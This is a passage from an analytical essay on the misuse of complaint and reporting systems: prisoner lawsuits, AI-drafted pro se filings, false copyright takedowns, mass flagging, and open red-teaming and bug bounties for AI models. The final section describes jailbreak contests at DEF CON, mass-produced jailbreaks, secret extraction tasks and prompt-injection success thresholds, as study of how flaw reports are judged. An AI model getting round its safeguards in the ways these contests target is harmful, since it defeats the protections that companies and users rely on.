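If the Prison Litigation Reform Act had removed only losing cases, prisoners would still have had about 5,400 successes in 2006, and their success rate would have been about 25% instead of 9.1%. More than two decades after the Act, the rate had only returned to roughly its earlier level, and prisoners had far fewer successes than before the Act.

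This suggests, but does not prove, that the barriers kept out good claims along with bad ones. The Act also made cases harder to win, so some claims that would have succeeded in 1995 may have reached a court and failed. The success rate had already begun falling before the Act, from 16.8% in 1992. Either way, there is no sign that the remaining cases were stronger.

Fenster and Schlanger give examples of serious claims that failed on technicalities. John Richardson developed gangrene and lost a leg after a prison doctor took him off insulin, and he sued the doctor. The court dismissed the case because his complaint to the prison described the lack of care that followed, not the decision to stop the insulin. Derrick Mack's case failed because he submitted handwritten copies instead of photocopies and didn't tell the prison that its photocopier was broken.

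Requiring people to complain internally first can save a court a lot of work, but it lets the accused institution control who gets to sue. In *Perttu v. Richards* (2025), a prisoner said that the official he accused of sexual abuse had destroyed his complaint forms. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury must decide whether a prisoner completed the complaints procedure if that question overlaps with the merits of the lawsuit.

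Fenster and Schlanger want Congress to repeal the Act, and argue that prisoners were not suing more often when it passed. The filing rate was lower than in the early 1980s, but it had risen from 20 per 1,000 prisoners in 1991 to nearly 25 in 1994. Because the prison population was also growing, the number of lawsuits rose by 60% between 1991 and 1995, which was a real problem for the courts even if the Act was a poor way to solve it.

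Their data also suggest a more precise solution, which is to restrict individual litigants rather than the roughly two million people covered by the Act. The data exclude about 8,000 lawsuits by one prisoner, Dale Maisano, because courts routinely dismiss his cases under special orders and the defendants don't have to do anything.

### More lawsuits since ChatGPT

Individual orders work less well when many different people start suing. Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. For about two decades, roughly 11% of these cases involved someone without a lawyer. In fiscal 2025 the share reached 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Another 29,323 had been filed in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

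These cases also generate more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries (the motions, responses, orders and other events a court records) in the first 180 days of each case. In the second quarter of 2025, the total per court from self-represented cases was 158% above its average before AI chatbots. Over the whole period from late 2022 to mid-2025, it was 64% above that average, because most of the growth came in 2025.

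The 158% rise reflects both more cases per court and more entries per case. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 = 1.87). Entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, so the extra paperwork does not come only from people representing themselves.

Shah and Levy then ran an AI detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, but 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The 18% includes complaints by lawyers, though it is often misread as the share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI. Lawyers are probably overrepresented in the sample, because lawyers and researchers supply most of the documents in the archive. With 200 complaints, the margin of error on the 18% is about five percentage points either way.

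### Did AI cause the increase?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in self-represented filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law could also have pushed people into court without a lawyer. It also questions the AI detector, but wrongly describes all 1,600 sampled complaints as self-represented. Self-represented filings also rose during the Great Recession, by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

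The recent increase is much larger, at 79% above the earlier average. Hardship also doesn't explain the increase well. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT appeared, but that share should have risen if poverty were driving the increase. The growth is also concentrated in types of case where writing the complaint is most of the work, and nearly absent in fields such as patents. AI is probably the main cause, although the political changes of 2025 may explain part of that year's jump.

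### Are the new cases frivolous?

Most of the evidence suggests that the new cases are about as good as the old ones. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases took as long to resolve as before and ended in similar ways. Among those that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. Some of these settlements may be nuisance payments, but a large number of worthless claims should have raised the dismissal rate far more.

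Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of self-represented complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson identified the AI-like complaints by features such as even sentence lengths and words AI often uses. These complaints contained more legal citations but were no more likely to win. The two studies are compatible because about 18% of the finished cases in this comparison had AI-like complaints, so a gap of 7.5 percentage points would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about 1.3 points.

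A surge in filings can consist of reasonable complaints. In Vermont, for example, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking the court to make the government decide their long-stalled applications. Online guides recommended drafting the complaint with a chatbot and filing in Vermont because its court was supposedly fast.

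Judges disagree about whether AI makes their work harder. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, reads filings from people without lawyers carefully because she knows how daunting it is to go to court alone (Kim, 2026, *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*). She told Kim that AI-drafted motions take less time because the arguments are easier to follow, though some contain invented material. Vera Scanlon, a magistrate judge in New York, has also seen "better pleadings", but one brief that seemed to make sense cited cases that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

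Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, calls the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". In one of his cases, Donald Sauve sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge with a handwritten complaint, which the court dismissed within a month. Three months later, Sauve returned with a typed complaint drafted with ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 other filings. Court staff had to read and catalogue all of them before Schiltz dismissed the case again, in a 14-page ruling. A fine would have achieved little, since Sauve was living in his car. Schiltz ordered the court to shred anything further that Sauve sent.

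### How courts are responding

Restrictions on repeat filers would miss most of the people who file AI-like complaints. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of these complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. Some of these people may have sued elsewhere, but few can have lost five cases.

Courts still use such restrictions in extreme cases. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from representing himself in his case after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In September, Florida judges had criticized a practising family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). In October, a British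 Columbia appeal judge, Susan Griffin, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*).

Several American judges require self-represented litigants to disclose their use of AI and certify their citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*. This may reduce citations to invented cases, but it does not reduce the number of lawsuits. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that members of the Judicial AI Consortium, a group of judges, want courts to manage cases better instead of restricting access.

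Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court, and relaxing the rules that stop federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. Only Congress can create permanent federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990. Unless judges can work faster, everyone will eventually wait longer as lawsuits become easier to file.

### Who ends up under an order?

A common objection to vexatious-litigant orders is that they fall on the poor. California's rules apply only to people without a lawyer, as the Daily Journal's *Handling vexatious litigants* explains, so they don't restrain a rich person who hires lawyers, however many cases that person loses. The rules exempt people with lawyers because lawyers risk their own money and licences if they file baseless claims. But lawyers also turn down good cases that are too small to pay, and the people with those cases have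 to sue alone.

Some repeat litigants are mentally ill. Psychiatrists have long described people who pursue a grievance compulsively and cannot accept any ruling against them. Neither California's count nor England's test depends on why someone keeps filing, and the threat of an order may not deter someone who cannot stop. An order could still help such a person in England, where each lost case can add the other side's legal costs to their debts.

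The people they sue can be vulnerable too. WomensLaw's *California Litigation Abuse* describes repeated lawsuits as a common way for abusers to continue domestic violence. A victim who must answer every claim, and perhaps face the abuser in court each time, needs the protection of an order more than a large company does.

It is hard to know how often these orders stop a good claim, because when a judge refuses permission, nobody finds out whether the case would have succeeded. Courts could let a small random sample of refused cases proceed, but the defendants would have to fight lawsuits that a judge had already found hopeless.

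## What goes wrong when anyone can flag another person's content?

Unlike a defendant in a lawsuit, the target of a flag can lose a post, video or account as soon as someone complains, so a false flag can cause harm even if the platform later rejects it.

### How a copyright takedown works

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American website can avoid paying damages for its users' copyright infringement, but only if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* gives the steps:

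1. The complainant sends a notice that identifies the work and the alleged copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use. This requires no lawyer, fee or registered copyright.
2. The website removes the material and tells the uploader.
3. The uploader can send a counter-notice saying that the removal was a mistake. It must include the uploader's name, address and phone number, and consent to being sued in federal court.
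4. The website forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has sued by then.

A false notice can keep a video offline for two weeks even if the uploader replies the same day. A website can ignore a notice it thinks is false, but it may have to pay damages if the notice is valid.

The law also requires more of the uploader than of the complainant. To contest a removal, uploaders must state under penalty of perjury that they believe it was a mistake. Complainants face that penalty only for lying about their authority to act for the copyright owner. A complainant who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages and legal fees, but only if someone sues and proves that the complainant knew it was false. Loren (2011) thought such lawsuits could change how copyright owners behave if people took them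 seriously. Techdirt's *YouTube Sues Guy Who Tried To Extort People Through Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019) said that courts "never seem to award anything" for false notices.

### Two strikes and a ransom

YouTube gives uploaders a "strike" when it removes a video after a copyright notice that they do not contest, and it generally closes accounts with three or more strikes. YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019) alleges that Christopher Brady of Omaha, Nebraska, used this rule for extortion.

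In January 2019, Brady sent false notices against two videos by each of two people who made videos about the computer game Minecraft. YouTube removed the videos and issued the strikes. Brady then anonymously demanded $150 through PayPal, or $75 in bitcoin, from one of them, ObbyRaidz, and threatened a third strike. He asked the other, Kenzo, for $300, or $200 in bitcoin.

A channel that earns $10,000 a year makes $150 in less than six days, so paying a blackmailer that amount is cheaper than losing the channel for a week, just as settling a nuisance suit is cheaper than defending it. But the blackmailer can demand more later.

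YouTube learned of the scheme only when the two users publicized it. It restored their videos and traced at least 15 online identities to Brady. That summer he sent four more false notices, this time against a user called Cxlvxn. YouTube believed he wanted Cxlvxn's home address, which a counter-notice had to include. Six days after filing a counter-notice, Cxlvxn reported a "swatting", a hoax emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. YouTube suspected Brady because of the timing.

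YouTube sued Brady in August 2019. In October, he settled, apologized, admitted sending dozens of false takedown notices and agreed to pay $25,000, according to the digital-rights group EFF (2019).

A $25,000 penalty would deter someone who expects to make $150 from a false notice if the chance of having to pay it were above 0.6%. But YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. Even if only 10,000 of those accounts belonged to would-be extortionists, YouTube would have to win the penalty in about 60 cases a year to reach that 0.6%.

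### How many notices are false?

The most thorough audit of takedown notices is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). The researchers and a team of law students checked by hand a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that Lumen, a public archive, collected between May and October 2013. All of the sampled requests appeared to come from automated systems.

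In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the copyrighted work. One notice in the archive was meant to remove a song by the singer Usher but targeted the film *House of Usher*. Another 7.3% raised a question of fair use, the legal exception that covers uses such as quoting a work to criticize it. Overall, 28.4% of the requests were questionable in some way.

A questionable request can still be right, for instance if the sender described the work badly but the copy was real. But the reviewers could not examine the material in 26% of cases, mostly because it was already gone, and assumed those requests were valid unless something suggested otherwise.

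The findings also provide little evidence about other websites, because Google received 99.4% of the notices and the archive did not include those sent to YouTube. A Nova Southeastern University commentary criticized news reports for applying the figure of nearly 30% to all takedown requests.

People acting for themselves sent a higher share of questionable requests than the automated systems did. In a second sample, of requests to Google's image search, 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of them, but 36.8% of the remaining requests were still questionable. According to EFF (2020), Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, has reported that about 10% of the notices it received met the formal requirements but targeted clear fair uses or uncopyrightable material, or contained clear misrepresentations.

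Automated notices have since multiplied. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed more than 5 billion requests in 2025, over 20 times the annual rate in the 2013 archive. One company, Link-Busters, sent 3.2 billion of them, mostly against pirate libraries. Google removed 54% of the reported links. Another 35% were not yet in its search index, so it blocked them in advance, and 8% were duplicates. Google took no action on the remaining 3% because it saw a problem with the request. Google probably leaves most of these decisions to software, which can miss mistakes, so the true error rate may be higher than 3%.

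YouTube publishes better figures on deliberate abuse. Between July and December 2023, its reviewers rejected 6.2% of the removal requests sent through its public web form as likely false claims of ownership, and another 6.5% as invalid for other reasons. The share rejected as likely false claims was 8.6% in early 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, and still above 6% in 2025. It was practically zero for requests sent through a tool reserved for selected companies.

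These figures include only the abuse that reviewers noticed. Brady's notices against the Minecraft users would have counted as successful removals, at least until the users went public.

Counter-notices correct few of the mistaken removals. In late 2023, uploaders contested 7.5% of removals made through the web form. Across all its tools, YouTube forwarded only 21% of counter-notices to the complainant, mostly because the others lacked required details or a valid reason. Fewer than 1% of all counter-notices led to a lawsuit, so at least 95% of the forwarded ones did not, and YouTube normally restores the video in such cases. Uploaders who complete the procedure usually succeed, but most never start it. Some did infringe copyright, and others may not want to give a stranger their address.

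### Flagging in groups

A single copyright notice can be enough to get content removed, but other kinds of flags often work only when there are many of them. A large platform receives too many flags for people to read them all, so software has to rank them and may hide a post or restrict an account before a moderator reviews it.

Platforms rarely publish their exact flagging rules, but a hypothetical one shows the weakness. Suppose a site hides any post that 50 people flag. If one viewer in 10,000 flags harmless posts, a harmless post with 500,000 viewers will be hidden even if nobody coordinates the flags. A group of 50 people could also hide any post they dislike. Requiring flags from 1% of a post's viewers instead would protect popular posts, but the group could still hide anything with up to 5,000 viewers.

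In 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, removed a network in Vietnam for what it calls mass reporting. The network had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government, filing hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target, according to *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021). Earlier that year, Facebook had removed another Vietnamese group, E47, whose members organized to report posts they did not like, as Pearson reported in *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*.

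In Indonesia, Meta took down a network of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages used to file false reports, mostly against people in the Wahhabi Muslim community. According to Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), members of the network created fake accounts that impersonated real people, then used those accounts to report the real people for impersonation.

The Vietnamese network relied mainly on real and duplicate accounts. Identity checks would stop the duplicates, but not a crowd of real people who each file one false report. Giving more weight to people whose past flags were accurate, as HackerOne does with its reputation scores, helps more. But an organized group can build a good record on easy cases before it attacks.

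People who file false complaints can now also use AI to fabricate evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit reports on operations against dissidents. The reports described fabricated complaints, some supported by AI-generated screenshots. In another case, operators had allegedly sent a platform forged US county court documents.

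According to one report, operators posted abuse under posts by the dissident Hui Bo until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. A moderator who saw only those replies might agree that they broke the rules. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, and officials may exaggerate in reports to their superiors. However, X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025.

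### Europe's two answers

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organizations that national regulators have approved for their expertise in a particular kind of illegal content. According to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers under the EU Digital Services* (2026), these organizations must be independent of the platforms, and regulators can withdraw the status if an organization's notices are inaccurate or poorly supported. The platform still decides whether to remove the content, as the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains.

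Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, sent platforms 29,640 notices in 2025, and the platforms removed the content in 97% of cases, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*. Point de Contact also screens reports from the public. It received 122,317 reports and classed 45,086 items as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. If each report concerned one item, this screening spared platforms from examining the other 63% of reports.

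The 97% may overstate the flagger's accuracy, because a platform that trusts the flagger may remove content without checking it closely. Platforms removed only 64% of the intimate images that the flagger reported as shared without consent, possibly because a moderator can't tell from an image whether the person in it agreed to its being shared.

Critics have called trusted flaggers an "opinion police", according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. Trusted flaggers' reports also get priority, so everyone else's wait longer unless the platform hires more reviewers. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how regulators should award, suspend and revoke trusted flagger status, and invited comments until July 10, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026).

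The other answer is Article 23 of the Act, which requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing notices for a time from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. It is hard to tell how often platforms do this, because each one reports its own suspensions and there seems to be no EU-wide total.

The rule should work against one person who files many false flags under the same name. It would have been less effective against Brady, who had 15 identities, and it does not apply to a group of 50 people who each file one false flag, because none of them does so frequently.

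### Up, down or labelled?

While a flag is pending, a platform can leave the post up, remove it at once or add a warning label. The best choice depends on how many flags are false and what each kind of mistake costs. Let f be the share of flags that are false, H the daily harm from a bad post that stays up, and L the daily cost of hiding a legitimate one. The average cost per flag for each day of waiting is

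leave up: (1 − f)H

remove: fL

Removing the post does less harm on average than leaving it up when f < H ÷ (H + L). If a label prevents 60% of the harm from a bad post but harms the author of a legitimate one 20% as much as removal would, the average harm with a label is 0.4(1 − f)H + 0.2fL. The table shows the least harmful default for three invented cases.

| Flagged post | H | L | Remove if false flags are | Label if they are | Leave up if they are |
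|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video | $100 | $100 | below 33% | 33–75% | above 75% |
| Intimate photo | $1,000 | $100 | below 83% | 83–97% | above 97% |
| Political post before an election | $100 | $1,000 | below 5% | 5–23% | above 23% |

The label figures overstate the benefit of labelling an intimate photo, because people can still see the photo. If labelling is not an option, removal is the better choice until 91% of flags are false.

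About 13% of the requests made through YouTube's web form were abusive or invalid. At that rate, a platform that doesn't check requests first should still remove ordinary videos immediately, but before an election it should label political posts rather than remove them.

A slower decision raises the cost of all three defaults equally, so the best default stays the same but the losses grow. At $100 a day, hiding a legitimate video for two weeks costs its owner $1,400, while hiding it for an hour costs about $4.

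Platforms' first moderation decisions are often wrong. Platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). This figure is not the share of flags that are false, because people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong, and many of these decisions did not start with a flag.

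The share of flags that are false also depends on whether the platform removes flagged posts before reviewing them. Immediate removal makes false flags effective and so attracts more of them. If posts stay up until a moderator has judged them, a false flag achieves little unless it fools the moderator. A platform that found 6% of flags to be false under one rule could not assume the same share under the other.

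A low average rate of false flags can also hide what happens to particular people. Even if only 6% of all flags are false, nearly all the flags against one dissident may be false. A platform could remove most flagged posts immediately but wait for a human decision when an account suddenly attracts far more flags than usual. However, a dangerous post may also attract a sudden burst of flags, and it would then stay up for longer.

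## Can AI companies let anyone report flaws in their models?

A moderator can judge a flagged post by looking at it. A report about an AI model describes something the model did once and may not do again, so the company first has to find out how often it happens. Deliberately looking for flaws such as harmful answers, false statements and insecure behaviour is called red-teaming. AI companies do much of this work in private, but in open red-teaming, outsiders probe a model and report what they find.

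### Why model flaws are harder to judge than software bugs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get ten good answers and then a bad one. A frivolous reporter can keep asking until a bad answer appears and submit only that one. But the same randomness also causes honest reports to be rejected when engineers can't reproduce the flaw. If a flaw appears in 10% of attempts, an engineer who asks the question once will miss it 90% of the time, and one who asks five times will still miss it 59% of the time.

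Whether an answer is a flaw depends on what the company says the model is for. Broad promises help frivolous reporters, because almost any bad answer breaks them. Honest reporters can have their reports rejected when the rules are vague or scattered across documents. At a public event in 2024, one model supported all common uses, according to its documentation. A participant showed that it gave legal advice, some of it invented, and the developer changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. Another of the developer's documents, which participants had not seen, already ruled it out, and a less generous panel could have used that document to reject the report.

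Someone who has found one way around a model's safeguards can reword it to produce as many examples as they like, which helps anyone paid per report. The duplicates can also hurt an honest reporter if a company tired of them closes a report of a separate weakness because it looks similar.

Repairs to AI models are rarely complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) points out that engineers can often patch a security hole, but AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. If a repair cuts a failure rate from 20% to 1% and users run into the situation 100,000 times a day, the model still fails 1,000 times a day. A frivolous reporter can try to seek another payment for the remaining failures. The company may also tell an honest reporter that the flaw is fixed because it tried the original prompt a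 few times and the failure didn't appear.

People also disagree about severity. The judges in 2024 found that the harm of an answer could depend on why the user asked, and that some material is illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. Reporters can exaggerate the harm, and companies can play it down. Since the company usually decides how severe a flaw is, this hurts honest reporters more.

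### Two experiments at DEF CON

In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, hosted a contest in which 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. According to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them for grading. The judges accepted 2,702, or 42.3%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%.

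*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, and that seven judges scored the results. If the judges divided the work equally, each scored about 900 submissions in two and a half days. Some tasks were easy to score, such as the most popular one, in which contestants had to extract a hidden credit card number and the answer was either right or wrong. Another depended on the judges' opinion, because contestants had to make the model contradict itself in a way that an outsider would find obvious.

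An accepted submission showed that a model could fail, but not how often. The models were also hard to compare. The event's final report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), says the data did not identify which company's model produced each answer. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra safeguards.

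Participants in the 2024 event had to provide stronger evidence than those the year before, showing that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, systematically failed to behave as its documentation claimed. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. That is 0.4 reports per person, compared with 2.8 the year before. The events differed in other ways, but the higher standard of evidence probably explains much of the drop.

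Each of the 200 reports still needed what McGregor and colleagues call a "mini-peer review". The panel made the quickest checks first and sent most reports back at that stage, usually because they gave only a single example of a well-known failure. This frustrated the hackers, because in ordinary software one working example proves that a vulnerability exists.

During the first day, the panel therefore began paying $50 for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. Participants responded by mass-producing jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If a new variant takes five minutes and a systematic report takes eight hours, the small reward works out to $600 an hour and the large one to about $63. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

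The small payments did some good, though. One security engineer first submitted single examples, which the panel rejected. He then earned some $50 rewards, but lost that income when the rules changed. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to build a systematic case. He earned $2,350 in total, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. A system that banned people after a few rejections would have excluded him on the first day.

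The panel also found that the event's software used OLMo's safety filter more permissively than expected, so many of the reports were as much about the set-up in Las Vegas as about the model.

### Who may report, and what counts?

The companies' own programmes avoid most of these difficulties by defining flaws narrowly. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) invites the public to report harmful actions by OpenAI's AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, but excludes jailbreaks. Google's AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks, along with "alignment issues". According to SecurityWeek, Google wants to hear about problems with a model's content but does not think rewards are the right way to handle them.

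Companies pay for jailbreaks in restricted programmes. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The jailbreak must be one general method that defeats a fixed set of biological safety tests. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Anthropic started an invitation-only programme in May 2025 and let people apply for an invitation. It also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

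| Programme | Who can take part | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | Anyone at the convention | Completing any of 21 set tasks |
| DEF CON 2024 | Anyone at the convention | Any systematic breach of the model's documentation |
| OpenAI safety bounty | The public | Listed types of harm, others case by case |
| Google AI bounty | The public | Security flaws and abuse, but not jailbreaks |
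| OpenAI biology bounty | Approved applicants | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed test |
| Anthropic's 2025 bounty | Invited researchers | Universal jailbreaks |

A fixed test makes judging easy, because everyone attacks the same target and each attempt either passes or fails. So OpenAI could probably judge the entries to its biology bounty even if anyone could enter. The restrictions make more sense as a way to stop dangerous methods from spreading. They also keep out people without the right background, and the non-disclosure agreement limits what participants can tell the public.

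The 2024 event was the only one of the six that combined open entry with a broad target. It had many specialists on site who could talk to each reporter in person, and McGregor and colleagues doubt it would have succeeded without them. They also suspect the panel coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. Doctors, lawyers and speakers of less common languages would find other flaws, and a company would need experts in those fields and languages to judge them.

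Narrow rules exclude flaws that nobody anticipated. OpenAI partly addresses this by also considering other flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". But the second condition excludes serious flaws that nobody knows how to fix, and many flaws in language models are like this.

Payments give a rough idea of the volume of valid reports. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products before it launched its separate AI programme. It pays up to $20,000 for a serious flaw in its main products, and bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise that to $30,000, according to heise online. OpenAI rewarded 409 vulnerabilities through its older security bounty between April 2023 and March 2026, about 12 a month, according to ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program to Address AI Abuse Risks*. In November 2026 it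 raised the top security reward to nearly $172,000, as Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

None of these figures includes rejected reports, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of reports is confirmed. The nearest evidence comes from Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's bounties. Submissions there more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Bugcrowd has many other clients, so reports on AI models may not have followed the same pattern. OpenAI still launched its public safety bounty in March, and Anthropic opened a formerly private security bounty to everyone in May, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*.

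### Standard reports, legal protection and shared disclosure

In 2025, MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and co-authors called for a standard format for flaw reports, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a shared system for telling every affected developer about a flaw. These proposals would have very different effects on the workload of handling reports.

A standard form does little by itself to prevent overload, because a language model can fill one in within seconds. It helps if a program can check the answers. The most useful details are the exact version and settings of the model, the full prompts and outputs, the number of attempts (including those where nothing went wrong), and the rule for deciding what counts as a failure. With these, a computer can repeat the test before anyone reads the report. Citing the sentence of company policy that the model broke also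 saves time, though a person has to decide whether it applies. Claims about severity or possible victims take the longest to check and are easy to exaggerate.

People will avoid a form that takes too long. In 2024 the organizers offered a structured data format developed by the UK's AI Safety Institute, but most accepted reports came through a simple web page because it was much less work. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer anyway, so nobody could mislead the panel by showing only the failures. A company could do the same with a test page that fills in the technical details automatically.

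A company can offer testers legal protection without spending time checking their reports. It promises not to sue or ban people for honest testing, and they can publish what they find if the company ignores them. McGregor, Longpre and their colleagues want this protection even at companies that have no reporting programme. The promise would also protect careless testers, so it needs limits, for example on accessing other users' data.

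Sharing reports among developers can save or multiply work, depending on who checks them first. Suppose 100 reports might apply to five developers' models, only five of the reports describe real flaws, and each report takes 3 hours to check. If all five developers check every report, they spend 1,500 hours in total. If one organization checks the reports first and passes the five real ones to every developer, it spends 300 hours and the developers spend 75 in total. But the organization would need access to all their models, and its list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to an attacker.

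AI companies already share some information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to exchange information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, but it is unclear how they use the agreement, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

### A report that a program can rerun

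Under OpenAI's safety bounty, if a reporter claims that text planted by a third party can take over a user's AI agent, the attack has to work at least 50% of the time. A program could apply such a rule automatically.

Suppose someone reports that a prompt made a model fail in k = 14 of n = 20 attempts, or 70%. The company cannot rely on that figure, because the reporter may have tried hundreds of prompts and sent in the luckiest result. So its program runs the same prompt 20 more times and accepts the report for human review if at least 10 attempts fail. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of passing is

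P(pass) = Σ C(20, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 10 to 20

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the 20 attempts fail. The table compares this test with a single attempt and with a longer test that requires 50 failures in 100.

| True failure rate | Passes after 1 attempt | Passes after 20 | Passes after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | under 0.01% | practically never |
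| 30% | 30% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 60% | 87% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If a prompt makes the model fail 70% of the time, an engineer who tries it once will wrongly reject the report three times out of ten. With 20 attempts, this happens only one time in 50. But if the failure rate is right at the threshold for accepting a report, the result depends on luck no matter how many attempts the engineer makes.

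The program can save money by testing in two stages. If someone sends 1,000 prompts that each fail 30% of the time, about 48 will pass the 20-attempt test by luck, and another 100 attempts on each of those will eliminate nearly all of them. This takes about 24,800 attempts, a quarter of the 100,000 needed to test every prompt 100 times.

A 50% threshold is far too high for rare but serious failures. An agent that leaks private data once in 100 uses is dangerous if a million people use it. The threshold could instead come from the company's own claims. Suppose a company promises in its documentation that its agent fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, and a reporter finds 10 failures in 1,000. The program runs 1,000 new attempts and accepts the report if at least five fail. If the company's claim is true, the chance of accepting the report is only about 0.4%. If the real failure rate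 is 1%, the chance is 97%.

These longer tests cost more. At 2 cents per attempt, a test of 1,000 attempts costs $20, so an attacker who filed 1,000 worthless reports would use up $20,000 of computing. A refundable $20 deposit per report would cover this cost but would also deter some volunteers.

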